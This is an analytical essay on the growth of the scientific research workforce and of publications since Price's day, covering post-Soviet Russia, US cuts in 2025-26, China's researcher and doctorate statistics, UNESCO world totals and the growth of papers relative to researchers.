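The Soviet Union was the other leading scientific power of Price's day. The Russian series starts in 1994, three years after the Soviet Union dissolved, when Russia still had 4.2 researchers per thousand inhabitants, against 2.9 in the United States. The number of researchers in Russia then fell by a fifth in four years, from 622,000 to 492,000. After a short pause it declined more slowly, to 397,000 in 2020, which was 36% fewer than in 1994. The total loss since Soviet times must be larger, because the collapse began before the series does.

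Price's logistic curve can't account for this, because it assumes a fixed ceiling and Russia's ceiling fell. The Soviet state had paid for a superpower's research system, much of it military. Russia had a much smaller economy and spent only 0.72% of its GDP on R&D in 1993. Government still funds about two-thirds of Russian research, and state institutes employ a third of the researchers, so there was little private money to employ the people the state could no longer support.

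Russia's R&D spending rose from 0.79% of GDP in 1994 to 1.20% in 2003, while its number of researchers fell by 22%. A government can raise a budget within a year, but scientists who have emigrated or moved into business rarely return, and training replacements takes years. Other countries' research workforces kept growing, and Russia's share of the world's researchers dropped from 7.3% in 2007 to 5.7% in 2013, according to UNESCO.

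### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

The United States is now also making large cuts. Scientific American's *When science is under siege, history offers a playbook* reports that since 2025 the Trump administration has cut more than 7,800 research grants and removed 25,000 scientists and related personnel from their jobs. Gresser, of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank critical of the administration, lists staff reductions of about a fifth at the US Geological Survey and NASA, a third at the Centers for Disease Control and a sixth at the weather and ocean agency NOAA.

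Congress has resisted part of this. The administration planned to cut federal R&D support from $197.5 billion in the 2025 fiscal year to $154 billion in 2026. Gresser cites a January 2026 tally in which the American Association for the Advancement of Science projected a 3.6% cut instead, with the largest budgets still undecided. But according to Scientific American, none of the money that Congress restored to the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research, reached the agency before mid-March 2026. For 2027 the administration has proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by 55%.

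The clearest official evidence concerns the government's own laboratories. In September 2026 NCSES reported that R&D spending in civilian federal facilities fell by 14% in the 2025 fiscal year, while spending in Defense Department facilities rose by 16%, so the total grew by 7%. These figures don't measure staff numbers, and they include less than nine months of the new policy because the fiscal year ended in September 2025.

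The most recent job figures, which Gresser takes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, show that scientific research jobs fell 2%, from 941,000 in December 2024 to 921,000 a year later, the first fall in a decade. These figures cannot include all American scientists, since the OECD counted 1.49 million American researchers in 2020, though Gresser treats them as a count of working scientists. They appear to be the bureau's payroll count for firms whose business is research services, which would include office staff and leave out most government, university and corporate laboratories. If so, they omit many of the places that were cut first.

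Growth in these jobs had also nearly stopped before the administration took office, after a boom during the pandemic. The total rose by 72,000 in 2021, 53,000 in 2022, 21,000 in 2023 and only 7,000 in 2024, so the cuts cannot explain all of the 20,000 jobs lost in 2025.

The losses are still small relative to the whole workforce. The 25,000 people removed from their jobs, not all of them researchers, equal 1.7% of the 1.49 million researchers of 2020. The OECD's revision of its estimate for 2019 was six times as large, so the cuts may be hard to see in the national totals even once those are published. The losses are a much larger share of the government's own research workforce, because civilian federal laboratories employed only about 57,000 researchers in 2020.

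The effect on recruitment could last longer. In the 2024 fiscal year the federal government paid for more than half of all academic research, which supports the training of most future researchers. In January 2026 it stopped processing immigrant visas for people from 75 countries. Funding for research outside defence fell by more than 20% between its 1960s peak and 1975, and Scientific American reports that American science took about a decade to regain its stability. The country could then still recruit from growing numbers of foreign students, and its companies were about to expand their research greatly. Companies may expand their research again, but foreign students now depend on the same government that is cutting the grants.

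## China's research workforce

China is the largest of the newcomers that Price expected to keep the world total growing. It had 471,400 full-time-equivalent researchers in 1991, fewer than the United States had in 1981, and 2.64 million in 2022. Both numbers come from *China Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*, a copy of the OECD series published by the data vendor CEIC. The same source lists 4.05 researchers per thousand employed people in 2023, up from 3.60 in 2022. If employment did not change, China had about 3.0 million researchers in 2023, twice the American total for 2020. According to UNESCO figures summarised by CONAHEC, China has had more researchers than the United States since 2011.

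### Two breaks in the series

China's research workforce began growing late. The number of researchers fell by 17.5% in 1998, and the number in companies fell by a third. That left about 480,000 researchers, barely more than in 1991, among some 700 million employed people, or 0.69 per thousand.

Part of the growth after that came from wider survey coverage. Before 2000, the survey of companies covered only large and medium-sized firms. Since then it has covered almost every industry and all firms above a certain size, so the count rose even where firms hired nobody.

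The 2009 change had the opposite effect. Until then, only independent research institutes used the Frascati Manual's work-based definition of a researcher. Companies and universities counted "scientists and engineers", an older UNESCO category based on training. In 2009 they adopted the Frascati definition too. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Full-time Equivalent of R&D Personnel (2009)* lists 1,152,311 researchers among 2,291,252 R&D personnel.

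CEIC's summary statistics allow an estimate of the size of the drop. The median of the 32 yearly totals from 1991 to 2022 is 1.18 million, so sixteen of those years had more researchers than that. Only thirteen of the years come after 2009, and 2009 itself was below the median, so at least three years before 2009 must have been above it. If those years were 2006 to 2008, and the number of researchers grew as fast as the number of R&D personnel, China reported at least 1.55 million researchers in 2008. In that case, the new definition removed at least a quarter of them.

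Ignoring the 2009 change in the definition of a researcher halves the measured growth rate. The increase from 1.55 million researchers in 2008 to 2.28 million in 2020 implies a doubling time of about 22 years, compared with 11 years when measured from 2009 under a single definition. Total R&D personnel are a better measure for the years before 2009, because reclassifying an engineer as a technician does not change the total. However, NCSES warns that the earlier totals did not meet OECD standards either, and the 2009 survey also covered more companies and institutes. The total rose by 17% that year, only slightly faster than in the years around it.

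| Measure | Period | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, old definition | 1991–1998 | 471,000 | about 480,000 | almost no growth |
| R&D personnel, old standards | 2003–2008 | 1,095,000 | 1,965,000 | 6 years |
| Researchers, new definition | 2009–2020 | 1,152,000 | 2,281,000 | 11 years |
| Researchers, new definition | 2020–2023 | 2,281,000 | about 2,970,000 | 8 years |
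| R&D personnel, new standards | 2009–2015 | 2,291,000 | 3,759,000 | 8 years |
| R&D personnel, new standards | 2015–2020 | 3,759,000 | 5,240,000 | 10 years |
| R&D personnel, new standards | 2020–2025 | 5,240,000 | 7,950,000 | 8 years |

The last two rows use official totals from Science and Technology Daily's *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (2026). Since 2009, the total number of personnel has grown faster than the number of researchers, and researchers' share of the total fell from 50% to 42% by 2022.

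OECD (2023) listed anomalies in China's data for 2019 to 2021. Chinese universities reported 42% more researchers in 2019 than a year earlier, an increase of about 150,000 people, while their research spending rose by only 23%. For 2020, China reported more researchers in manufacturing than in all companies together. The OECD withheld several indicators until it had an explanation. A Chinese official, speaking for himself, told Science|Business that mistakes in the reported numbers might be part of the cause. By September 2023, China had confirmed errors in its company data and revised the data, and the OECD published the national totals unchanged. Even if the entire university increase in 2019 were spurious, the doubling time from 2009 to 2020 would lengthen only from 11 years to 12.

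### Doctorates in two bursts

In *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth*, Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues (2021) compiled figures on China's doctorates in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine from education ministry records. Universities awarded 9,038 in 2000, 34,801 in 2010 and 49,498 in 2019. The doubling time was about five years in the first decade and about eighteen in the second. ITIF (2025), an American technology policy think tank, reports average growth of 9% a year since 2000, which combines a period of very fast growth with a period of slow growth.

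A second period of rapid growth followed. Universities awarded 62,578 doctorates in all fields in 2019 and 112,900 in 2025, according to the education ministry's communiqué, *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026). At that rate, the number doubles every seven years. In 2021, Zwetsloot and colleagues projected 77,179 doctorates in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine for 2025. The actual number was about 89,000 if those fields kept their 2019 share of 79%.

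Comparisons with the United States depend on which fields are included. Under the definition of science and engineering used by NSF's governing board, American universities still awarded slightly more doctorates than Chinese universities in 2019, 43,398 to 41,890. That definition includes the social sciences, and it counts medical doctorates in the United States but not in China. Without the 3,150 American medical doctorates, China would have been ahead. NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026) gives 53,000 doctorates for China in 2022 and 45,000 for the United States in 2023.

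### Universities, budgets and companies

The government began sharply expanding university admissions in 1999, and doctoral training grew with them. It approved 728 new doctoral programmes in 2003 and another 605 in 2006. Growth slowed when officials shifted their focus to quality, then recovered as the education ministry roughly doubled its spending on higher education between 2012 and 2021. The number of students starting doctorates in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine rose by nearly 40%, from 59,670 in 2016 to 83,134 in 2019.

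China also planned the growth of its research spending. National guidelines for 2006 to 2020 set a target of 2% of GDP for R&D by 2010 and at least 2.5% by 2020. *Measuring China's Innovation System* (Schaaper, 2009) called this extremely ambitious because spending would have to rise by at least 10 to 15% every year. China narrowly missed the 2020 target, spending 2.36% of GDP, but reached 2.80% in 2025. From 2020 to 2025, spending rose by 61%, before adjusting for inflation, and R&D personnel by 52%. Under Price's rule that costs rise with the square of the number of scientists, spending would have risen by 130%.

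Companies employed 27% of Chinese researchers in 1991 and 58% in 2022, and account for about two-thirds of the increase in researchers between those years. Some of the companies' increase is relabelling, because the government turned some of its own institutes into enterprises and counted their staff as company researchers from 2000. The growth is clearer since 2010. DBnomics' *Total researchers by sectors of performance*, a copy of European Union statistics, gives 739,891 company researchers for 2010, and a later DBnomics copy gives 1,776,988 for 2023, which is a doubling about every ten years.

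Scientists who came home from abroad can't explain much of the growth in China's research workforce. American universities awarded about 14,000 doctorates in science, engineering and medicine to foreign students in 2019, and at least three-quarters of such graduates have historically stayed for ten years or more. Even if all of these students had been Chinese and a quarter had gone home, China would have gained about 3,500 people a year. Its own universities awarded fourteen times that number of doctorates. Scientists returning from other countries, or with master's degrees, would add to the 3,500. Returning scientists may well matter more as laboratory heads and teachers than for their numbers.

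### The quality objection

More doctorates do not mean more capable scientists if new programmes admit weaker students or teach them badly. Zwetsloot and colleagues responded to this concern by noting that about 45% of Chinese doctorates came from the country's most elite universities and about 80% from universities run by the central government. Of the 42 universities in the elite group, 21 ranked among the top 200 in the world in 2020.

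From 2015 to 2019, growth in China's doctoral education shifted towards weaker universities, though most of it still took place in stronger ones. The elite universities' yearly output rose by 2,105 doctorates while the national output rose by 8,800, so their share of the total fell from 46% to 43%. Universities run by the central government took in about 65% of the additional doctoral students over those years, well below their 80% share of graduates.

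The 2019 total may also overstate the number of research doctorates, because 9,668 of the degrees were in medicine, which includes clinical training and Chinese medicine as well as research. Without medicine the total falls by a fifth, to 39,830, which still exceeds the American total counted the same way.

It is also unclear how many graduates go on to do research. A 2019 Peking University study found that roughly two-thirds of doctorate holders in private companies had jobs that involved no R&D. Fewer than half of American doctorate holders work in R&D, so the Chinese figure is weak evidence against Chinese degrees in particular.

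Published work gives a more direct test of whether recruits became worse as their numbers grew. NSF's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise* reports that 0.4% of China's articles were highly cited in 2006 and 1.3% in 2022. If "highly cited" has its usual meaning, the most cited 1% of articles in the world, China went from well below average to somewhat above it while its workforce was multiplying. Down To Earth's *China surpasses US in research spending* reports that China led the world in most-cited papers by 2022, and that in 2024 it led the United States by 17% in the Nature Index, a count of articles in selective journals. Citation counts somewhat overstate a large country's performance, since its scientists cite one another. But the highly cited share tripled, and it should have fallen if recruits had become much worse.

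These measures give little information about most of the people counted. In 2009, China's R&D personnel spent 79% of their time on experimental development, which means turning existing knowledge into new products and processes. Much of that work never leads to a paper.

### Room to grow

China still has far fewer researchers for its size than the other countries in the table. The table compares China's researcher density in 2023 with that of the United States in 2020, Japan in 2022 and South Korea in 2021, and gives the number of researchers China would have at each density with its present workforce. The last column assumes the growth rate of 2009 to 2020.

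| Country | Researchers per 1,000 workers | R&D as a share of GDP, 2024 | China's researchers at this density | Years to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.05 | 2.69% | 3.0 million | |
| United States | 9.2 | 3.44% | 6.7 million | 13 |
| Japan | 10.2 | 3.62% | 7.5 million | 15 |
| South Korea | 16.7 | 5.13% | 12.3 million | 23 |

China appears to have much less room to expand its research workforce when judged by its R&D spending, as reported in NCSES's *Discovery*, than by its researcher density. Its density is less than half the American one, but it already spends more than three-quarters as large a share of GDP on R&D, 2.58% in 2023. If it had the American density, and each researcher cost as much relative to the average worker's output as now, R&D would take 5.9% of GDP, more than South Korea spends.

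Germany had 17.9 R&D personnel per thousand employed people in 2023, according to *R&D personnel in selected EU and OECD countries*, a table from the German research ministry (BMFTR). China had about 10. Germany's figure is 1.8 times China's for all R&D personnel and 2.7 times for researchers alone. One reason the gap is wider for researchers is that Chinese researchers work with more support staff, or that Chinese statisticians count more people as support staff. China could close part of the gap in researchers by promoting or reclassifying technicians, without hiring anyone new.

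Shrinking age groups also lower the limit on the number of researchers. At the end of 2025, the National Bureau of Statistics of China counted 868.8 million people aged 15 to 59 and 212.8 million under 15, an average of 19.3 million and 14.2 million per year of age. If every working-age group were as small as today's groups of children, the working-age population would be 27% smaller. At the American density of researchers, China would then have 5.0 million researchers, not 6.7 million. This change will take several decades.

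The effect on recruitment will also be slow. In 2025, 17.2 million pupils finished lower secondary school, 18.6 million finished primary school and 14.6 million started it. The number of people reaching university age will therefore grow until about 2031 and then shrink, and the smaller age groups will reach the age for finishing a doctorate in the 2040s. Higher education already enrols the equivalent of 61% of its age group, so the expansion that began in 1999 cannot be repeated on the same scale. Doctoral study can still expand, since only 201,600 students began a doctorate in 2025, equal to about 4% of that year's ordinary bachelor's graduates.

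### The slowdown since 2023

The newest figures point to slower growth. National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* reports total R&D spending and spending per full-time equivalent, and dividing the first by the second gives about 7.24 million R&D personnel in 2023 and 7.57 million in 2024. With the official total of 7.95 million for 2025, yearly growth was:

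| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 11.1% | 13.9% | 4.6% | 5.0% |

In a separate series, DBnomics' *Full-time Equivalent of R&D Personnel of Large and Medium-sized Industrial Enterprises*, growth also slowed, from 12% in 2023 to 5% in 2024. R&D spending slowed much less, growing by 8.9% in 2024 and about 8% in 2025.

This slowdown may not be the start of saturation. China's R&D personnel grew by only 1.3% in 2015, and large industrial firms employed only 0.5% more of them in 2019 than in 2015, yet the national total more than doubled between 2015 and 2025. Growth of 5% a year would also double the workforce in about fourteen years, which is still within Price's range for unchecked growth.

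The job market is a stronger reason for doubt than two slow years. China added about 380,000 R&D personnel in 2025. That year its universities awarded 5.3 million bachelor's degrees and 1.17 million postgraduate degrees, including 112,900 doctorates. Even if 3% of existing R&D staff also had to be replaced, openings would have totaled about 600,000. Most graduates never aim for research, but employers still have plenty of people to choose from. In a 2020 survey by the recruitment firm Zhaopin, 11.2% of new doctorate holders were still looking for work around graduation, compared with 27.9% of bachelor's graduates. The pandemic may have inflated both figures.

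The number of new doctorates in China will keep rising regardless of how many researchers employers hire. Zwetsloot and colleagues found that for every 100 students who started a doctorate in science, engineering, agriculture or medicine, about 93 graduated six years later. If that held for all fields, students who started in 2025 would earn about 187,000 doctorates in 2031, two-thirds more than were awarded in 2025. American physics was in a similar position in 1968, three years before its doctorates peaked. China's companies are hiring far more people than American physics employers were then, but if growth stays near 5%, the number of new doctorates will rise faster than the number of research jobs.

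## The world total since 1960

Price expected the newer scientific countries to keep the world total doubling every ten to fifteen years while the early leaders slowed. This is roughly what happened for papers. Neither total has levelled off, but the number of researchers has grown more slowly than the number of papers, doubling about every 20 to 25 years in this century.

### Counting the world's researchers

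UNESCO, the United Nations (UN) agency for education, science and culture, adds up the full-time-equivalent (FTE) researchers that national surveys report. According to CONAHEC, its 2015 report counted 7.8 million in 2013, 21% more than in 2007, which gives a doubling time of

6 × ln 2 / ln 1.21 ≈ 22 years

The next report, published in 2021, covered 2014 to 2018. Science|Business reports that the number of scientists grew by 13.7% over those four years, to 8.8 million, a rate that would also double the total every 22 years. These figures imply 7.8 million researchers in 2014, the same total that the earlier report gave for 2013, so UNESCO probably revised its counts between the two reports.

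The UN also tracks researchers per million inhabitants as a development indicator. Thessaloniki City of Gastronomy's *Industry, Innovation and Infrastructure*, which appears to reprint UN text, gives 1,022 for 2010, 1,160 for 2015 and 1,342 for 2020. Istanbul Medipol University's *Goal 9 • Industry, Innovation and Infrastructure* gives 1,143 for 2015 and 1,352 for 2021. The most recent UN figures are 1,137 for 2015 and 1,420 for 2022.

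| Measure | Period | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2007–2013 | 6.4 million | 7.8 million | 22 years |
| Researchers | 2014–2018 | 7.8 million | 8.85 million | 22 years |
| Researchers per million people | 2010–2020 | 1,022 | 1,342 | 25 years |
| Researchers per million people | 2015–2021 | 1,143 | 1,352 | 25 years |
| Researchers per million people | 2015–2022 | 1,137 | 1,420 | 22 years |

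Because world population was growing by about 1% a year, the per-head figures imply that the number of researchers doubled every 16 to 19 years, somewhat faster than UNESCO's totals imply.

All these counts are incomplete. In *How many researchers are there in the world?*, Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2021) object that the 7.8 million figure is based on employers' reports from the G20 group of large economies, about a tenth of all countries, although universities in more than 160 countries award doctorates. They add that the American figure, a sixth of the total, is extrapolated from data about twenty years old.

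The per-head figures seem to leave out many people too. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reports that sub-Saharan Africa had 0.7% of the world's researchers in 2018, or 124 per million inhabitants. That share is about 62,000 researchers, which at 124 per million implies a population of 500 million. The region had more than a billion people, so the average probably covers only the countries that report. Ayan and colleagues found no usable data for Nigeria or Kenya.

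For that reason, multiplying 1,420 per million by the 2022 population of eight billion gives 11.3 million, which is probably too high. Extending UNESCO's 2018 count at its recent growth rate gives 10.1 million. Missing countries affect the size of the total far more than its growth rate, provided the same countries are missing each time.

China's change of definition in 2009 could distort the growth rate more. Bournemouth University notes that the 2015 report revised the Chinese figures downward. If UNESCO left the older, looser count in its 2007 total, that total was too high by perhaps half a million. Growth from 2007 to 2013 would then have been about 31%, and the doubling time about 15 years. The figures for 2014 to 2018 do not have this problem.

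### From 1961 to the first UNESCO totals

The evidence for earlier decades is much thinner. The best-known estimate comes from Gastfriend's essay *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. He finds that the number of scientists has doubled about every 18 years since 1961, slightly slower than Price's figure of 15 years.

He counted doctorates, not scientists, in the United States, Britain, Australia, India and China. The American series goes back to 1900, but most of the others start in 1999. For the missing years he drew a straight line back to the date of each country's first doctorate. He argues that this matters little, because these countries awarded few doctorates in 1999 compared with the United States.

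Estimating past output with a straight line makes growth look too slow. Suppose a country awarded its first doctorate in 1920 and 8,000 in 1999. A straight line between them gives about 4,150 for 1961. If output had doubled every fifteen years, it would have been about 1,380 in 1961, and growth since then would have been nearly sixfold instead of twofold. But the choice of countries makes growth look too fast, since it includes China, which grew fastest, and leaves out the Soviet Union, Germany, France and Japan. These errors may not cancel out, so the 18 years is only a rough estimate.

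Gastfriend also tested Price's claim about living scientists. Assuming that people earn doctorates at 27 and die at 80, he found that exactly 90% of the people who had earned one since 1900 were still alive. With 53 years of life after the doctorate, a steady doubling time of 18 years would give 87%, and one of 16 years would give 90%. The 90% therefore partly reflects the faster growth before 1971, when the American output of doctorates levelled off.

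Goodstein had concluded the opposite in 1994, arguing mainly from American data that growth had stopped for good around 1970. Gastfriend replies that China began to compensate in the 1980s, so the total kept growing exponentially. His reply is convincing for the whole period but weak for the years just after 1971. By then the largest country in Gastfriend's sample had levelled off, China had not yet begun to compensate, and his method made the figures for most of the other countries rise in straight lines. The five-country total can hardly have grown fast in those years. Goodstein's account fits the evidence he had at the time, and growth in newcomer countries later made up for the pause.

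*Is More Science Really Less Science?* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2025) cites a second, direct estimate of the workforce by the sociologist Mike Zapp. He finds that since 1980 the R&D workforce has tripled in higher-income countries and doubled in middle-income ones, which implies doubling times of about 25 and 40 years. The middle-income estimate seems too low, since the number of researchers in China grew more than fivefold between 1991 and 2022.

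Growth in the world's researchers has thus dropped from the 5 to 7% a year that Price reported to between 3 and 4%. That could be the beginning of saturation. If the number of researchers follows a logistic curve, doubling every fifteen years when far below its ceiling, growth of 3.2% around 2010 would mean it had reached just under a third of a ceiling of about 23 million. Growth would then have slowed to about 2.9% by 2016. UNESCO's totals give 3.2% a year both for 2007 to 2013 and for 2014 to 2018. But over four years, growth rates of 2.9% and 3.2% would produce totals only about 1% apart, which is less than the difference between UN editions in the figure for 2015. So UNESCO's totals show no slowdown, but they are not precise enough to rule out a ceiling of 23 million.

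### China's share of the growth

China accounts for about two-fifths of the growth in the world's researchers since 2000, by a rough calculation. Extrapolating UNESCO's 2007 total back to 2000 at the same pace gives about 5.2 million researchers. China had about 0.5 million of them, if researchers made up half of its R&D personnel, as they did in 2009. By 2022 it had 2.64 million, an increase of 2.1 million. The world total grew by between 4.9 and 6.1 million, depending on which 2022 figure is right, so China's share of that growth was between 35 and 44%.

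Outside China, the number of researchers doubled only every 25 to 33 years over this period, a rate similar to that of the United States since 1981.

News reports of UNESCO's figures can be misleading about China's role. The New Times writes that China dominated the increase from 2014 to 2018, but also that the number of researchers in China grew by 11.5%, less than the world's 13.7%. At its average growth rate from 2009 to 2020, China's total would have grown by about 28% in four years. UN News' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* attributes nearly two-thirds of an increase to the United States and China, but this seems to be the increase in spending.

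### How fast papers have multiplied

Estimates for papers range from a doubling every nine years to one every twenty-four, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, counted the 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in the Web of Science, a database of selected journals. Output grew by 2.96% a year, doubling every 23.7 years. To estimate earlier growth, they sorted the 756 million references in those publications by the year of the cited work. The number of cited works per year doubled about every 156 years until about 1750, every 30 years until 1926, and every 8.9 years until 2000.

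The last of these rates combines growth in the literature with the declining citation of old papers. A paper from 1940 enters the count only if someone still cited it after 1980, and scientists mostly cite recent work. Bornmann and Mutz therefore warn that the rate overstates the literature's growth. If the literature doubled every 23.7 years, a paper's chance of being cited would have to halve with every 14 years of age to account for the rest of the increase. Price had estimated that it halved every ten years, so the declining citation of old papers could plausibly explain most of the difference.

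Nevertheless, a doubling time of 8.9 years has become a popular figure for the growth of science. Gastfriend reports that the number of papers published each year was doubling every nine years. Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, write that published articles have increased by 8 to 9% annually since 1980. Their other figures contradict this. They count just over 7,000 papers with authors from more than one country in 1980, about 2% of the total, which implies some 350,000 papers that year. At 8.5% annual growth, there would have been about 9 million papers in 2020, but Baker and colleagues estimate 3.5 million.

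The Web of Science count has its own weakness, because the database keeps adding journals. Bornmann and Mutz cite a study by Michels and Schmoch, which found that the number of articles rose by 34% from 2000 to 2008, half from growth in science and half from the database's wider coverage. Real growth of 17% in eight years means a doubling time of 35 years.

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, a successor study under the same title, combined four databases, two of which go back before 1850. They fitted exponential curves to the running total of publications and let the growth rate change at dates that the model chose. Their fit produced these periods:

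| Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

A single curve fitted to the whole record gives a growth rate of 4.10% a year, or a doubling time of 17.3 years. Since 1952 the rate has been close to Price's, with no later break. His "fundamental law" of steady growth looks less secure, because the rate changed several times over the whole record and the period just before his own work was one of the slower ones.

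Bornmann and colleagues also tested Price's S-shaped curve and rejected it. They compared models using a score that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. For all publications, a single exponential scored 2,019 and a single logistic curve 2,206. In the physical and technical sciences, the logistic curve did slightly better, with 3,331 against 3,346. Models with several periods scored much better than either. The comparison shows that 350 years of publications do not form a single S-curve, but it is a poor test of whether growth has slowed recently, because the logistic curve also had to fit the seventeenth century.

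Slowdowns are also harder to see in a running total. Suppose the total had been growing by 5.08% a year until 1980, and yearly output then slowed to the 2.96% growth that Bornmann and Mutz measured. Between 1980 and 2018, yearly output would have been doubling every 24 years, but the running total would still have doubled about every 18 years on average. Bornmann and colleagues attribute the gap between the two studies' growth rates to the longer period they covered, but the change from yearly to cumulative counts must account for part of it.

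Baker and colleagues collected yearly counts over a much longer period, using data on 3.3 million papers in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine from the first and fifth year of each decade between 1900 and 2020. They used a weighted sample before 1970 and a full count afterwards. They included only journals that together receive 95% of citations, which excludes "predatory" journals that publish almost anything for a fee. Their total of 3.5 million papers for 2020 must be an estimate, because it exceeds the number of papers in the whole dataset.

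The number of papers published grew tenfold, from 350,000 in 1980 to 3.5 million in 2020, which is an average of one doubling every 12 years. The total for 2010 is less certain. Baker and Powell's article for general readers gives 440,000 international papers that year, and the later study gives more than 250,000. Both put the international share at 22%, which implies a total of 2 million papers from the first figure and more than 1.1 million from the second. The doubling time between 1980 and 2010 is therefore anywhere from 12 to 18 years. Baker and colleagues also cite a study of 89 million papers, led by Yuxiao Dong, which found that output doubled every 12 years from 1900 to 2015.

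Growth has slowed the most in the number of journals, the measure behind Price's best-known curve. In the data of Baker and colleagues, the number of mainstream journals rose from 486 in 1950 to 3,902 in 1980, doubling every ten years. The next doubling took about 27 years, and from 2010 to 2020 the number grew from 8,337 to only about 9,500. Publishers have mostly handled the additional papers by publishing more in each journal.

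### Why papers have outgrown researchers

The number of papers has grown by about 6% a year since 1980, according to Baker and colleagues, while UNESCO's count of researchers has grown by about 3% a year. Higher productivity per scientist does not seem to explain the difference. Bornmann and colleagues rejected that explanation because Fanelli and Larivière found no rise in output per person once credit is divided among co-authors.

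A better explanation is that paper authors are a different and faster-growing group than the researchers that governments count. In Dong's data, the number of publishing scientists doubled every 11 years, slightly faster than the number of papers. Authors include doctors, students and others who spend a few weeks a year on research, each of whom counts as one author but only a small fraction of a full-time-equivalent researcher. Larger teams bring in more of these people, and the average collaborative paper went from two or three authors in 1980 to six in 2010.

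Most researchers write few papers or none. About 80% of American researchers and 58% of Chinese ones work in companies, while university scientists contributed to 90% of papers in 2020. The number of papers therefore follows the growth of universities more closely than that of the whole workforce. The number of universities and colleges that published research rose from 7,270 in 1980 to about 41,000 in 2020, and most of those new to publishing must already have had teaching staff. A lecturer who begins to publish adds papers without adding much to the count of researchers.

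Some of the increase comes from databases adding journals and from authors dividing one project into several short papers, a practice known as "salami slicing". Bornmann and Mutz mention salami slicing as a limitation of every publication count.

Since 2023, authors have also been able to write papers with the help of AI chatbots. The long series end in 2018 and 2020, too early to measure the effect. In the computer science papers that Li and colleagues examined, which run to 2025, established authors' output rose 41%. Chatbots may have contributed to this rise, but so may competition for jobs. If writing papers keeps getting easier, paper counts will become an even poorer guide to the number of scientists, but the surveys of employers will be unaffected.

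### Was Price's prediction false?

Baker and colleagues call Price's forecast "strikingly false". They say he predicted that limited resources would soon end rapid progress and bring a "scientific doomsday", and that the 3.5 million papers published in 2020 show he was wrong. Baker and Powell call it perhaps the most stunningly incorrect forecast in the study of science.

Part of what Price expected did not happen. He expected growth in the leading countries to break down between 1980 and 1995, but both the American and the British research workforces were larger in 2000 than in 1980. Spending has also risen less steeply than he feared. Science|Business reports that world research spending rose by 19% between 2014 and 2018, while the number of researchers rose by 13.7%. Under Price's rule that costs rise with the square of the number of scientists, spending would have risen by 29%.

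Price's doomsday passage describes what would happen if growth did not slow, to argue that it had to. He forecast saturation only for the leading countries and predicted continued growth for the world as a whole, so refuting him takes evidence about particular countries. That evidence is mixed. The American workforce slowed about as much as his curve implies, although it did not follow the curve's shape, while France and Britain did not saturate on his timetable.

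Price's forecast for the world was, if anything, too optimistic about growth in the number of scientists. A researcher workforce that had doubled every 15 years since 1960 would have grown about 18-fold by 2022, and one that doubled every 22 years would have grown about sevenfold. Baker and colleagues base their conclusion on papers, which are not enough to determine the supply of scientists. Late in their article, they acknowledge that Price was right that exponential growth eventually slows, and that the number of university scientists has grown more slowly than it did in the early twentieth century.

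### Universities as the source of growth

Baker and colleagues explain the growth of science by the growth of higher education. Families want degrees for their children, so governments and students pay universities to teach them. Universities hire professors, who spend part of their time on research. Teaching income pays for laboratories and salaries that research grants alone would not cover. The professors also train doctoral students, some of whom go on to staff new universities. At a large American research university, 80 to 100 undergraduates may support each science professor, and assistants and technicians often outnumber the professors by two to one.

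In their data, the share of young people worldwide in higher education rose from 0.2% in 1900 to 12.4% in 1980 and 40% in 2020. The share of papers with a university author rose along with it, from between 30% and 50% to 90%. They also cite studies of eight countries in which scientific output was more closely related to the education subsidy than to population or government research funding.

This would explain why science kept growing in many countries whose governments had other priorities. Price treated scientists as a cost that the public would eventually refuse to pay, but if students bring in the money, the limit to growth is further off.

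But this explanation fits the growth in papers better than the growth in researchers. Universities employ only 12% of American researchers, and companies accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in China. Universities train the people companies hire, but companies must still want to hire them. American physics doctorates fell by 47% in the 1970s because jobs and grants disappeared, even though universities were still teaching. The figures are also partly circular. UNESCO's count of researchers includes master's and doctoral students who do research, according to Our World in Data, so larger graduate schools increase the count even before their students find jobs.

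If mass higher education drives science, the limit on enrollment matters. Ethical Marketing News' *Number of students in higher education more than doubled in 20 years*, apparently a copy of a UNESCO release, gives about 100 million students in 2000 and 269 million in 2024, or 43% of the usual age group. Student numbers doubled about every 17 years. If the age group stays the same size, enrollment can grow at most 2.3-fold before everyone is enrolled, which would take about twenty years at the recent pace.

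Baker and colleagues disagree. South Korea already enrols almost everyone of university age, which in their view shows that nothing stops other countries from doing the same, and about 60% of the world's young people are still outside higher education. But South Korea is now closing universities because it has too few young people. Baker and colleagues name falling birth rates and political interference as the main threats to growth, and cite evidence that restrictions on academic freedom are associated with fewer publications. Most of the remaining room for growth is in Africa, South America and parts of Southeast Asia, where universities have the least money for research.

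### The ceiling with today's numbers

Price's calculation started from the United States, where about 2% of workers were scientists or technical staff. The world figure is far lower, at 1,420 researchers per million people (0.14%) in 2022, so the number of researchers could grow much more before the projection became absurd.

By the UN's figures this share doubles every 22 to 25 years. To reach 1% of the population it must grow by a factor of seven, which takes

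log₂ (10,000 / 1,420) ≈ 2.8 doublings

That is 62 to 70 years from 2022. The table gives the dates for other levels as well.

| Share of people doing research | Doubling every 22 years | Doubling every 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45% (United States, 2020) | 2059 | 2064 |
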